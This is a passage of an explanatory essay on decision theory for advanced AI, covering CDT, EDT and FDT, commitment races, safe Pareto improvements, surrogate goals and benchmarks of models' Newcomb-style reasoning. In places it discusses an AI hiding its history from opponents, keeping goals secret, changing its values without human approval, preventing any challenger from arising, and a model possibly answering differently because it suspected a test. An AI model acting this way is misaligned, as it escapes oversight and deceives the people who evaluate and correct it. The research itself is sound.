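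EDT agents would rewrite themselves too. Suppose an investing AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the AI a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying is proof that there is no scandal. The researcher therefore collects $100 million 99.6% of the time, although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any letter arrives, the same agent can work out that a policy of paying would cost it $99.6 million on average, so it would rewrite itself to refuse.

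The rewritten EDT agent would still differ from Son-of-CDT. If an EDT agent thinks, when it rewrites itself, that its choice is evidence about what distant agents choose, it can commit to cooperating with them whatever it learns later. A CDT agent sees no benefit in that commitment, so its successors lack it too.

A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it when able to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional decision theory (FDT) is stable, as far as anyone knows, in "fair" problems, which are roughly those where the outcome depends on what agents choose and not on which theory led them to choose it. In one of their tests, a blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that an agent will pay. An FDT agent who receives a blackmail letter because of such a mistake still refuses to pay. She doesn't wish she could switch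 to causal decision theory (CDT) even temporarily, because agents who would do that get more letters.

However, stability doesn't show that a theory is correct. Son-of-CDT is also stable, and so are the values of an AI that wants only paperclips and protects that goal. An AI that improved itself until it saw nothing left to improve could end up with any of several decision theories, depending on where it started.

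### Yudkowsky, Cohen and the last cent

In a 2018 online discussion, Michael Cohen, who works on AI safety, put the chance of a good outcome above 99% if people built a superintelligence with the right values that followed CDT. He accepted that it would soon rewrite itself, but he trusted whatever it would become. He therefore suggested moving researchers from decision theory to other problems, such as how to give an AI goals that refer to the real world.

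Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed, and used the ultimatum game to explain why. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer follows CDT and the responder follows a logical decision theory. The responder adopts a policy of refusing anything less than $9.99. The proposer foresees this and treats the policy as fixed, so he offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

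Cohen asked why an AI that was alone in the world couldn't replace itself with something unexploitable before such an opponent appeared. Yudkowsky answered that the replacement would have the same weakness. When the CDT agent designs its successor, it predicts that the opponent will refuse less than $9.99 from any successor. It doesn't think its design can affect that policy, so it builds a successor that gives in. The opponent has already worked out that a CDT agent would reason this way, so it loses nothing by holding out.

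This argument requires a stubborn opponent, one that bases its policy on the original agent's reasoning and disregards the successor it actually meets. Other opponents might read the successor's code and respond to that. They would accept $5 from a successor that never offered more, so a CDT agent that expected to meet them would build such a successor. If the agent doesn't know which kind of opponent is coming and has to give its successor one fixed offer, offering $5 earns $5 from an opponent that responds to the code and nothing from a stubborn one, whereas offering $9.99 earns a cent from both. The agent should choose the $5 offer if it sees more than a 0.2% chance that the opponent will respond to the code. Son-of-CDT does very badly only when it can tell that it is facing a stubborn opponent.

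In a related objection, Cohen argued that "Son-of-CDT" could be almost anything, because what a CDT agent builds depends on the opponents it expects. If those opponents treat some kind of newly created agent fairly, the CDT agent will build that kind. If they treat none fairly, they must be bullying every agent created since the first CDT reasoner. Some humans have already reasoned that way, so it is too late to avoid having a CDT predecessor. Even an AI built to follow a logical decision theory might get one cent if its human designer had a CDT ancestor.

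Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, and that CDT agents would tend to converge on building it. Neither of them gave a proof. Soares and Fallenstein's rule is to follow the policy with the best physical effects, as judged at the time of the rewrite. This does specify a definite procedure, but how that procedure behaves depends on which opponents the agent expects, as Cohen said.

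Linda Linsefors, another participant, pointed out that the opponent has to know where the successor came from. An AI could hide its history, pretend it had always followed a logical decision theory, or leave the opponent unsure. This might work against an opponent that has to gather evidence about the AI, but it would be less useful against one that could work out what sort of AI a civilisation like ours was likely to build.

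Cohen also argued that the first superintelligence, if nothing limited its power, would secure its position by preventing any challenger from arising. He admitted that relying on this would concede a good deal of Yudkowsky's argument. But he wouldn't count any outcome as a win unless the AI could prevent challengers, and once it could, he saw nothing more to gain from a better decision theory. Yudkowsky thought developers might get away with CDT in a first AI that had a limited task, considered only what was near in space, time and probability, and could not freely rewrite itself.

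Cohen's argument about securing a position is strong when applied to rivals on Earth, but an AI that controlled the whole planet still couldn't stop distant civilisations from building AIs. Those AIs wouldn't take everything it has, though, because Son-of-CDT would ignore distant agents' threats as well as their offers unless it suspected that it was in a simulation. It would still miss out on trade with them, as a plain CDT agent does in the earlier two-region example. Someone who feared distant threats more than they valued distant trade might find this acceptable.

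### Would proof of a sure loss change its mind?

An AI might also abandon CDT after seeing proof that it loses money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3. It is worth 75 cents on average, so he can expect to lose 25 cents.

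A buyer who follows CDT buys a box anyway. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. To him, box 1 has a *p*₀ + *p*₂ chance of containing money and box 2 has a *p*₀ + *p*₁ chance. These sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them must be ½ or more. Because he treats the contents as independent of his choice, he values at least one of the boxes at $1.50 or more.

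Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he would buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

The seller doesn't need to predict especially well. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer will still think one of them is worth at least $1.01, although the box he buys is worth only about 99 cents on average. Ordinary people are more predictable than that in some games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. An AI could be even more predictable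 if the seller has its source code.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a related trap for decisions in which an agent's causal and evidential expectations differ. The agent makes the decision and bets on its outcome in a single act, using its causal expectations. Before it learns anything else, it is offered a second bet, which it evaluates using its evidential expectations. The two bets together can guarantee a loss.

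None of this gives a CDT agent a reason, by its own standards, to switch to EDT. If the buyer could rewrite himself on Monday, he could no longer affect Sunday's prediction, so he would commit to buying the more promising box and expect to gain at least 50 cents. He would save the 20-cent fee but still lose 25 cents on average. If he could rewrite himself on Saturday, he would commit to buying nothing, because the seller's prediction would then depend on the commitment. Rewriting himself therefore protects him only from predictions made after the rewrite.

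The buyer could also repair CDT without giving it up. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version in which he considers several probability distributions and judges each option by whichever is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 under another, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect against his twin. An AI that adopted this repair would avoid losing money to the seller but have no more reason than before to cooperate with distant agents.

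The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT leads to the purchase. On the version of CDT he prefers, a choice must still look best to the agent at the moment of choosing. As soon as the buyer leans towards box 1, he has evidence that the seller foresaw it and put the money in box 2, and vice versa, so he stays undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he has an even chance of getting the $3 and gains 50 cents on average, which is more than the EDT buyer gets by going home. Oesterheld and Conitzer partly answer this by noting that the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will leave the choice to chance.

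Schwarz finds a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a debt of $100 in the one before. A CDT agent always swaps and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

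Schwarz answers that the two agents were in different positions. The CDT agent had a debt of $100 and did well to get rid of it for $60, while the EDT agent had an empty box and passed up the chance to buy $100 for $60. CDT's supporters use the same defence in Newcomb's problem, and a superintelligent CDT agent could use it too. It could admit that agents like itself do worse in such games, blame the predictor, and keep following CDT.

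An EDT agent also makes choices that look foolish, such as paying $100 million in response to the letter about the scandal. Clifton and a co-author argue more generally that requiring a decision procedure to "perform well" gives little guidance about what to do. One reason is that decision theories disagree about what performing well means, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

### Values, or priors?

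In a later online discussion, researchers disagreed about how far decision theories would converge as AIs became more intelligent. One compared decision theory to values and saw no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to reach the same decision theory, since CDT agents and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agents. Another found this very hard to believe, because greater intelligence seemed so likely to lead an agent to cooperate with its copies.

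The second researcher preferred to compare decision theories with priors, the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence. Two people who start with very different views about whether a coin is biased will nearly agree after enough tosses, as long as both gave the truth some chance at the start. Someone who gave a bias zero probability will never come to believe in it. Priors therefore converge within classes, and decision theories might do the same. The researcher guessed that all actual minds would be in one class, but had little confidence in this because nobody had studied it.

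The practical difference between the two researchers' views is smaller than it sounds. The second did not claim complete convergence, and the first agreed that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate in some games against copies. This partial convergence may be enough for most dealings on Earth, but it is not enough for acausal dominance, which requires cooperation with agents that the rewrite can never affect.

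The comparison with priors also suggests that an AI's uncertainty matters. A strict CDT agent resembles the person who gave a bias zero probability, but an AI might be unsure which decision theory is right, as many people are. An AI that gave EDT a 1% chance of being right might cooperate if, according to EDT, it would gain a million times what it gave up. This requires comparing stakes across decision theories, which is controversial. If the AI accepted such comparisons, developers might only need to avoid making it certain of CDT, rather than install the correct theory. Some kinds of training could encourage that certainty.

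Even an AI that would eventually find the right decision theory might find it too late. DiGiovanni doubts that AIs will converge on a right answer, especially in time for their most important decisions. He thinks people may need "decision theory alignment", meaning that an AI's decision theory, like its values, must suit their goals. The researcher who compared decision theory to values suggested making AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would avoid acting on a decision theory that people might reject after careful thought, and would help them work out which one they accept. This would postpone the final choice, but developers would still have to make the AI willing to wait.

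### If no theory is the right one

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog essay, denies that there is a right decision theory for an AI to find. It compares arguments about the best decision theory to arguments about the best programming language, and contrasts both with questions about the structure of benzene, which have a definite answer. It also argues that "leads to better outcomes", the test most people would use to compare decision theories, can mean at least eight things, and that different meanings favour different theories.

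The essay argues that once someone says exactly which meaning of "better" they have in mind, there is nothing left to dispute. In Newcomb's problem, "better" could mean that an agent would do better by choosing that way if a miracle overrode its programming at the moment of choice. CDT wins in this sense, because the predictor didn't foresee the miracle, so taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000. "Better" could also mean that the agents who actually choose that way end up richer, in which case EDT wins. A third meaning concerns which way of reasoning programmers should give an AI so that the AI does well.

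One reader objected that people before modern chemistry might have said the same about theories of matter. They had several ways of thinking about materials, each useful to cooks or metalworkers, and no obvious reason to expect a single theory to replace them. Decision theory has had breakthroughs, such as probability theory and game theory, and may have more. Another reader defended the essay but noticed that people who argue for cooperation across the multiverse seem to think there is a fact about what it is rational to do, rather than treating decision theory as just a useful tool.

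If the essay is right, intelligence alone can't lead an AI to the correct decision theory, because there isn't one. AIs might still converge if they shared a standard for judging theories, but that standard would come from how people built and trained them. Decision theory would then look more like values, and a developer would naturally ask the programmer's version of the question.

The developer's own decision theory affects the answer, though. A developer who follows CDT would count only what the new AI causes, so she would see no benefit in making it disposed to cooperate with distant agents. One who follows EDT could see a benefit, because she would also count her choice as evidence about the AIs that similar developers are building elsewhere.

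## Could developers shape how an AI bargains instead?

A developer could shape an AI's bargaining policy (what it demands, when it makes commitments and how it responds to threats) without changing its ultimate values or general decision theory. The main reason to try this is that two AIs with good values and a sensible decision theory can still ruin each other by making incompatible commitments.

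### Two AIs that each demand 60%

In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can build a successor that will insist on 60% of it whatever happens, and each needs time to verify what the other has built. Both may therefore build such a successor before either learns that the other has.

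To put numbers on this, suppose there are 100 units and a fight would leave each AI with 10. An AI that has made no commitment accepts 40 when it meets one that has, and two uncommitted AIs split the resource evenly. The first AI's payoff comes first:

| | Second AI waits | Second AI locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **First AI locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

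Locking in gains an AI 10 units if the other AI waits and loses it 30 if the other also locks in. An AI therefore does best by locking in whenever it thinks the other is less than 25% likely to do so. If both put the chance at 20%, both lock in, and they lose 80 of the 100 units.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that care only about consequences as both "bullies", because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats however those threats arose. When two such agents bargain, each gains by committing before the other, so each commits sooner than it would if it could take its time to think.

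Good values don't remove the problem, because the table is the same whatever the AIs want the units for. Good values may even make a fight worse for us, because an opponent can hurt an AI that cares about people by hurting people. Kokotajlo warns that if an aligned AI got into enough fights, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximiser.

A sense of fairness can also cause a fight. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution described earlier. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and the first AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution splits the units evenly, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the second AI two-thirds because it can use twice as much. The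 second AI asks for 67 units in good faith, and the first goes to war because it considers the demand bullying.

Skill at prediction doesn't help much either. If the second AI knows that the first can foresee its commitments, the second can safely lock in 60, because the first will predict this and settle for 40. Being a good predictor leaves the first AI with 10 units less than an even split. It could protect itself by committing before it looks at what the other is doing, but then it would know as little as the AIs that both locked in.

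One possible repair is a revocable commitment, in which each AI demands 60 unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. CLR points out that the other AI could exploit this by demanding a lot and waiting for the first to back down, so each has a reason to keep its demand unconditional. Another is an open-minded commitment, which an AI would reconsider if it discovered something it had never thought of. It would then do what it would have committed to had it known. This would guard against foolish early promises, but a rival might try to trigger a reconsideration by supplying the discovery.

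Kokotajlo isn't certain that any of this is a big problem, because people seldom fight ruinous wars over such things and reputation restrains most bullies. But he argues that an AI could make a lifelong vow just by altering its code, that it could make far worse threats than people can, and that it might not expect to meet others who would punish it for weakness. He would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than aligning values.

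### When the other party can only be predicted

A distant AI can't seize anything here. But it could do things in its own region that are very bad by our AI's values, because it predicts that our AI would refuse some demand. Neither side can send a warning, inspect the other's code or propose a pause. The order in time also doesn't matter, because the AI that "moves first" is the one whose commitment the other takes as given when deciding, even if the first mover exists a billion years later.

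Kokotajlo thinks this makes the race more intense. An AI can't bluff a party that is modelling its actual reasoning, and the longer it thinks about that party, the more chance it has to learn of a commitment and submit to it. The AI also has a strong incentive to become updateless early, which amounts to making a great many commitments at once. Updatelessness can preserve cooperation among distant agents, but an AI that adopts it too soon may be stuck with whatever it believed at the time. A strict CDT agent would stay out of the distant race for the same reason that it ignores distant offers.

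One proposal is for an AI not to simulate the other party before committing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on this idea, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. That leaves the more modest claim that if two AIs' commitments overlap only slightly, the AIs might be able to stop the overlap from escalating into disaster.

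### Safe Pareto improvements

If it is hard to stop AIs from making incompatible demands, developers could try to make the resulting conflict less destructive. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) do this. They are "safe" because they leave no party worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints an expert negotiator. If both negotiators send an army, there is a war and each country loses 3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. The parliaments can't assign probabilities to what their negotiators will do.

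The parliaments can still improve matters. Each tells its negotiator to leave the army at home and send only the country's leader to claim the desert, on condition that the other parliament does the same. It also tells the negotiator to treat both leaders claiming the desert as if it were as bad as war, perhaps by threatening to dock the negotiator's pay if it happens. The negotiators now face the same game as before with different labels, so they should make the same choices. But where the countries would have gone to war, their leaders now argue in the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All the other results stay the same.

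Formally, let *G* be the original game, *G*′ the replacement and Π(*G*) whatever outcome the negotiators reach in *G*. Then *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*, with certainty.

The proof that the desert example qualifies assumes that negotiators never pick an option when another is better whatever the opponent does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

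An ordinary compromise would be simpler, but the parties may not agree that it is an improvement. If each AI expects to get 60 because it thinks the other will back down, neither will settle for 50. An SPI avoids this dispute because it is better than the original whichever of them is right.

Not every game has an SPI, but side payments make them more common. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies them to a game of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver can also concede completely, which nobody would normally choose but which produces a larger total payoff. If the drivers agree to use that option and share the proceeds, they can replace every payoff *v* with ½*v* + 2.5, so that each gets −2 in a crash, a driver who swerves alone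 gets 3 and the other still gets 5. In tests on randomly generated games, side payments made SPIs substantially more frequent and more valuable.

### Giving a threat a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an SPI designed for threats. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an agent who fears death threats comes to care just as much about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. If the agent refuses to pay and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the result is a sphere rather than a death.

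The earlier warehouse case shows what this could save. A criminal threatens to burn a warehouse of 10,000 malaria nets unless he is paid the price of 1,000. Suppose the AI pays 70% of the time, the criminal always carries out his threat when it refuses, and the fire costs him $500. The developer then changes the AI's values so that the criminal burning $500 of his own money is exactly as bad to the AI as losing the warehouse.

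| Threat | AI pays (70%) | AI refuses (30%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the warehouse | 1,000 nets | 10,000 nets | 3,700 nets |
| Burn $500 | 1,000 nets | 0 nets | 700 nets |

The criminal is as likely to be paid as before, and when he isn't paid, he spends as much as before. The AI still loses an average of 700 nets to extortion, so the developer would want other defences as well.

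So far the criminal has no reason to prefer the new threat. CLR suggests making it slightly cheaper for him. If the AI gives in to a threat to burn $490 as often as to a threat against the warehouse, he saves $3 on average by switching.

The criminal must also believe that the AI really cares about the surrogate goal. Baumann notes that once an agent has adopted such a goal, it has an incentive to keep it secret, since publicity invites threats. A criminal who can inspect or simulate the AI could check for himself, and a developer could announce the goal before training the AI to have it.

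The AI's response to the new threat also has to closely match its response to the original one. If the AI gave in less often to the new threat, the criminal would go back to the warehouse. He might also punish the developer for the trick by harming something the developer cares about. If the AI gave in more often, it would attract more criminals. A match that holds today may fail later, for example if platinum becomes cheap. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side may know how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes the substitute hard to calibrate.

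Lastly, the criminal shouldn't gain by making both threats at once. Baumann therefore suggests a substitute that can be scaled up, for example to a bigger sphere, so that a criminal who wants to make a bigger threat can do so without also threatening the original target.

A surrogate goal should affect an AI's behaviour only under threat, though it adds something to the AI's preferences and so may seem to be a change of values. The AI doesn't need to actually dislike platinum, because a policy of responding to both kinds of threat in the same way would be enough.

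In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to get language models to treat a substitute threat like an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on hostile advertisements, and a substitute, such as burning $100. Instructing a model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, and a method using three prompts came close. The first prompt asks the model whether it faces a substitute threat, the second has it rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and the third asks for its answer without mentioning surrogate goals.

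The three-step method had fewer side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models, GPT-3.5 and others of its era, were far weaker than today's and could only give in or refuse. It is less clear what "the same response" would mean for an agent that could call the police, run its own advertisements or bring in a third party.

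### When would each side agree?

An SPI benefits everyone if everyone uses it, but each agent must still decide whether to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this choice for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would clash and both programs are willing to renegotiate, they switch to an outcome that both prefer to the clash.

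They prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent will want to use a program that guarantees every agent at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. If every efficient split in the 60% example gives each AI at least 40, both get at least 40 after a clash instead of 10. That may leave 20 units unused, but sharing them out could reward stubbornness. An AI gives its rival no new reason to be stubborn if it falls back only to outcomes where the rival gets no more than it would have by conceding.

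However, the rival might be stubborn anyway, because the fallback makes clashes less damaging. Suppose that in the original game each AI locks in a demand for 60 a quarter of the time, a rate at which neither would gain by changing. Each gets 47.5 on average. Adding the fallback raises that average to about 49.4 if they keep locking in at the same rate. But locking in is now never worse than waiting, and it is better if the other AI waits. If both respond by always locking in, each gets only 40, which is less than they averaged without the fallback.

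CLR's agenda treats this as a central question and considers two tests. An AI passes the first, participation independence, if it demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. It passes the second, foreknowledge independence, if it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An AI that demands 60 from everyone passes the first test but fails the second if it demands that much only because it expects a fallback. CLR doesn't yet know which test other AIs would insist on.

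The answer affects when developers should act. An AI that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because it could lose something it cares about in a clash, but an AI that sets its demands first and plans to adopt the goal later lacks that reason. If other AIs insist on foreknowledge independence, an AI may need to have its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

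The agenda also questions three assumptions behind the proof. The first is that agents commit simultaneously, whereas real ones might announce a commitment early to influence others. The second is that agents can verify both what a rival will do and what it would have done in other circumstances. The third is that agents believe nobody will bargain harder against them because they are willing to renegotiate. That belief is reasonable if a rival would lose the fallback by bargaining harder, but less reasonable if the rival applies a crude rule to everyone who uses SPIs.

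### What CLR wants from developers now

CLR mainly asks AI companies to avoid ruling out SPIs by accident. One example is a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. Under this rule, if a war between AIs killed everyone, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR would add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human. It sees little risk in this, but a developer worried about misalignment might hesitate to let an AI change its values when no human can check the change.

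Other measures include putting good explanations of SPIs in training data and giving AIs and their overseers a checklist of ways they could lose the option of using one. CLR is also building tests of whether current models endorse rash commitments, overlook an SPI when one would clearly help, or misjudge other parties' incentives. It has found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, and it wants a benchmark to track which parts of the research it can hand over to them as they improve. It acknowledges that the tests may be weak evidence about future AIs, and that training a model to be wary of commitments could delay useful ones.

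### Compared with changing values or decision theory

Work on bargaining is useful even if acausal dominance is false, because rival companies' AIs could get into a commitment race over computing power or territory. Most of the theory of SPIs also suits these AIs better than distant ones, because it assumes that agents can inspect each other's code or make enforceable agreements. A distant AI, by contrast, would have to predict which harmless target ours had adopted, which would be hard if the target were as specific as a platinum sphere of one exact size.

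Developers also need less agreement about decision theory. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can both see that arguing in a desert is better than fighting in one. The proof that agents will choose to renegotiate applies more readily to CDT agents, though. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that the proof requires each agent either to ignore its own commitment as evidence about others' commitments or to treat it as very weak evidence. An EDT agent bargaining with a near-copy of itself does neither. Such agents are the most likely to cooperate at a distance, so the proof doesn't cover the case that matters most if acausal dominance is true.

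SPIs also do less than the other two options might, because they limit the damage from conflict but don't make an AI seek out trade. A misaligned CDT agent that handled threats perfectly would still produce only 100 X in the earlier two-region example. SPIs most help people whose AI shares their values, because that AI's enemies would otherwise have a reason to threaten what those people care about.

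### Which improvement, who finds it, and does it last?

Agents may disagree about which SPI to use. Two countries might both prefer a lottery for a piece of territory to a war over it, while one wants the odds to match its chance of winning the war and the other wants a coin toss. If neither gives way, they still risk war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whichever SPI the other proposes, since even the less favourable lottery is better than war. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each side name a set of acceptable outcomes, so the two can agree whenever their sets overlap. This gives them their guarantee, and they show that nothing better can be guaranteed in general. Finnveden has since noticed that their program offers its fallback too readily, which could encourage a rival to bargain harder. CLR thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't confirmed it.

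Capable AIs may also not need the help. CLR expects them to use SPIs by default, but worries that a less capable AI or a hurried human might first make a commitment that rules SPIs out. Macé and colleagues add that an AI could become very powerful without ever needing to avoid a bargaining failure. These replies support inexpensive precautions more than a large programme, because developers' efforts help only where AIs would otherwise have missed the opportunity.

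An AI might also abandon its bargaining policy after reflecting on it. Yudkowsky, who came up with surrogate goals independently, doubted that they would last. An AI that now cares about platinum spheres has a reason to adopt a second surrogate goal to protect them. It might also delete the first goal, since having it attracts threats. Baumann answers that the AI could be made to care about keeping its new goals, though he admits that a ban on changing them might block good changes too. An updateless AI wouldn't need the ban. It would keep taking threats against the spheres seriously because that was the best policy for its original goals. But a developer who relies on this answer still has to care about the AI's decision theory.

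Oesterheld also points out that an SPI that beats an AI's default way of bargaining may not beat every alternative. On reflection, the AI in the warehouse case might abandon both the default and the surrogate goal and refuse to pay anyone. CLR suggests looking for SPIs that improve on any policy an AI might start from, including refusing to pay. An AI that never pays could still use a surrogate goal, which would save the nets whenever a criminal misjudged the AI and carried out his threat.

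## How do current models reason about such decisions, and can training change it?

Language models already face simple versions of these choices, because companies run many copies of one model and let them interact. Researchers have measured models' competence (whether a model can say what each decision theory recommends), attitude (which recommendation it favours) and behaviour (what it does when it is one of the players). A model could explain why CDT recommends defecting against a twin, say that CDT is mistaken, and then defect anyway.

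### Competence and attitude

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour, and one test showed a tendency to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Such tests can easily measure something other than decision theory. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to strengthen or weaken various tendencies, including one-boxing, by altering a model's internal activity. The model is told to respond as someone who trusts predictors and puts long-term outcomes first to get one-boxing answers, and as someone who doubts predictors and wants an immediate reward to get two-boxing answers. But a CDT agent can be patient, trust the predictor completely and still take both boxes.

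Oesterheld and colleagues released a more careful test in 2024, made up of handwritten multiple-choice questions about cases like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test competence, for instance by asking what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. They have objectively correct answers, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitude, for example by asking whether to take one box or two.

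In the 2024 study, models that did better on the competence questions also tended to side with EDT on the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. Letting a model think longer raised both its competence and its agreement with EDT. The correlation between competence and agreement with EDT is about 0.8 across many companies' models, but it is nearly perfect among Anthropic's models and only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. Something in how each company trains its models may therefore matter as well as capability.

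The best models answer almost all of the competence questions correctly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Fable 5 gets 98% of them right.

The attitude scores don't clearly distinguish support for EDT from support for FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. The apparent preference for EDT may therefore be closer to a preference for FDT.

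In one transcript, Mythos 5 considered the letter described earlier about a possible scandal and refused to pay the $100 million that an EDT agent would pay. It also recognised the case, named the paper it came from and noted which answer that paper defends. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have answered this way partly because it suspected a test.

Some attitude questions are about more than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give it. Cooper, who helped build the benchmark, found 16 such questions among those where Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. She thinks EDT and FDT agree on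 13 of the other 17, so the model's leaning away from CDT is strong but not complete.

The wording of the question can also affect a model's answer. In one informal test of Newcomb's problem, a Claude Fable model took both boxes when asked plainly, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think. The model may have been partly reporting expert opinion in its first answer.

### What models do when the other player is similar

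Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put nine models in a prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even when told the other player was 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels. It became much more consistent when the prompt also named a test that the similarity score was supposedly based on.

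The six models behaved roughly as an EDT agent would. Kundu and colleagues work out when cooperation is stable if each player assumes that, if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise change nothing. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome once *b* is above ½. The models needed somewhat more similarity than that to cooperate.

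The models' written reasoning also fits this pattern. Getting the best result for oneself was an important consideration for all the models, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't affect, as a causal decision theorist would.

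The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites evidence that models trained for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. This is consistent with more capable models favouring EDT, because EDT gives a model no reason to cooperate with a stranger whose choices are uncorrelated with its own. A model could therefore become less generous to such strangers while cooperating more with its copies. In experiments reported in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, the model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as it did with a correlated copy.

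The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence about how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

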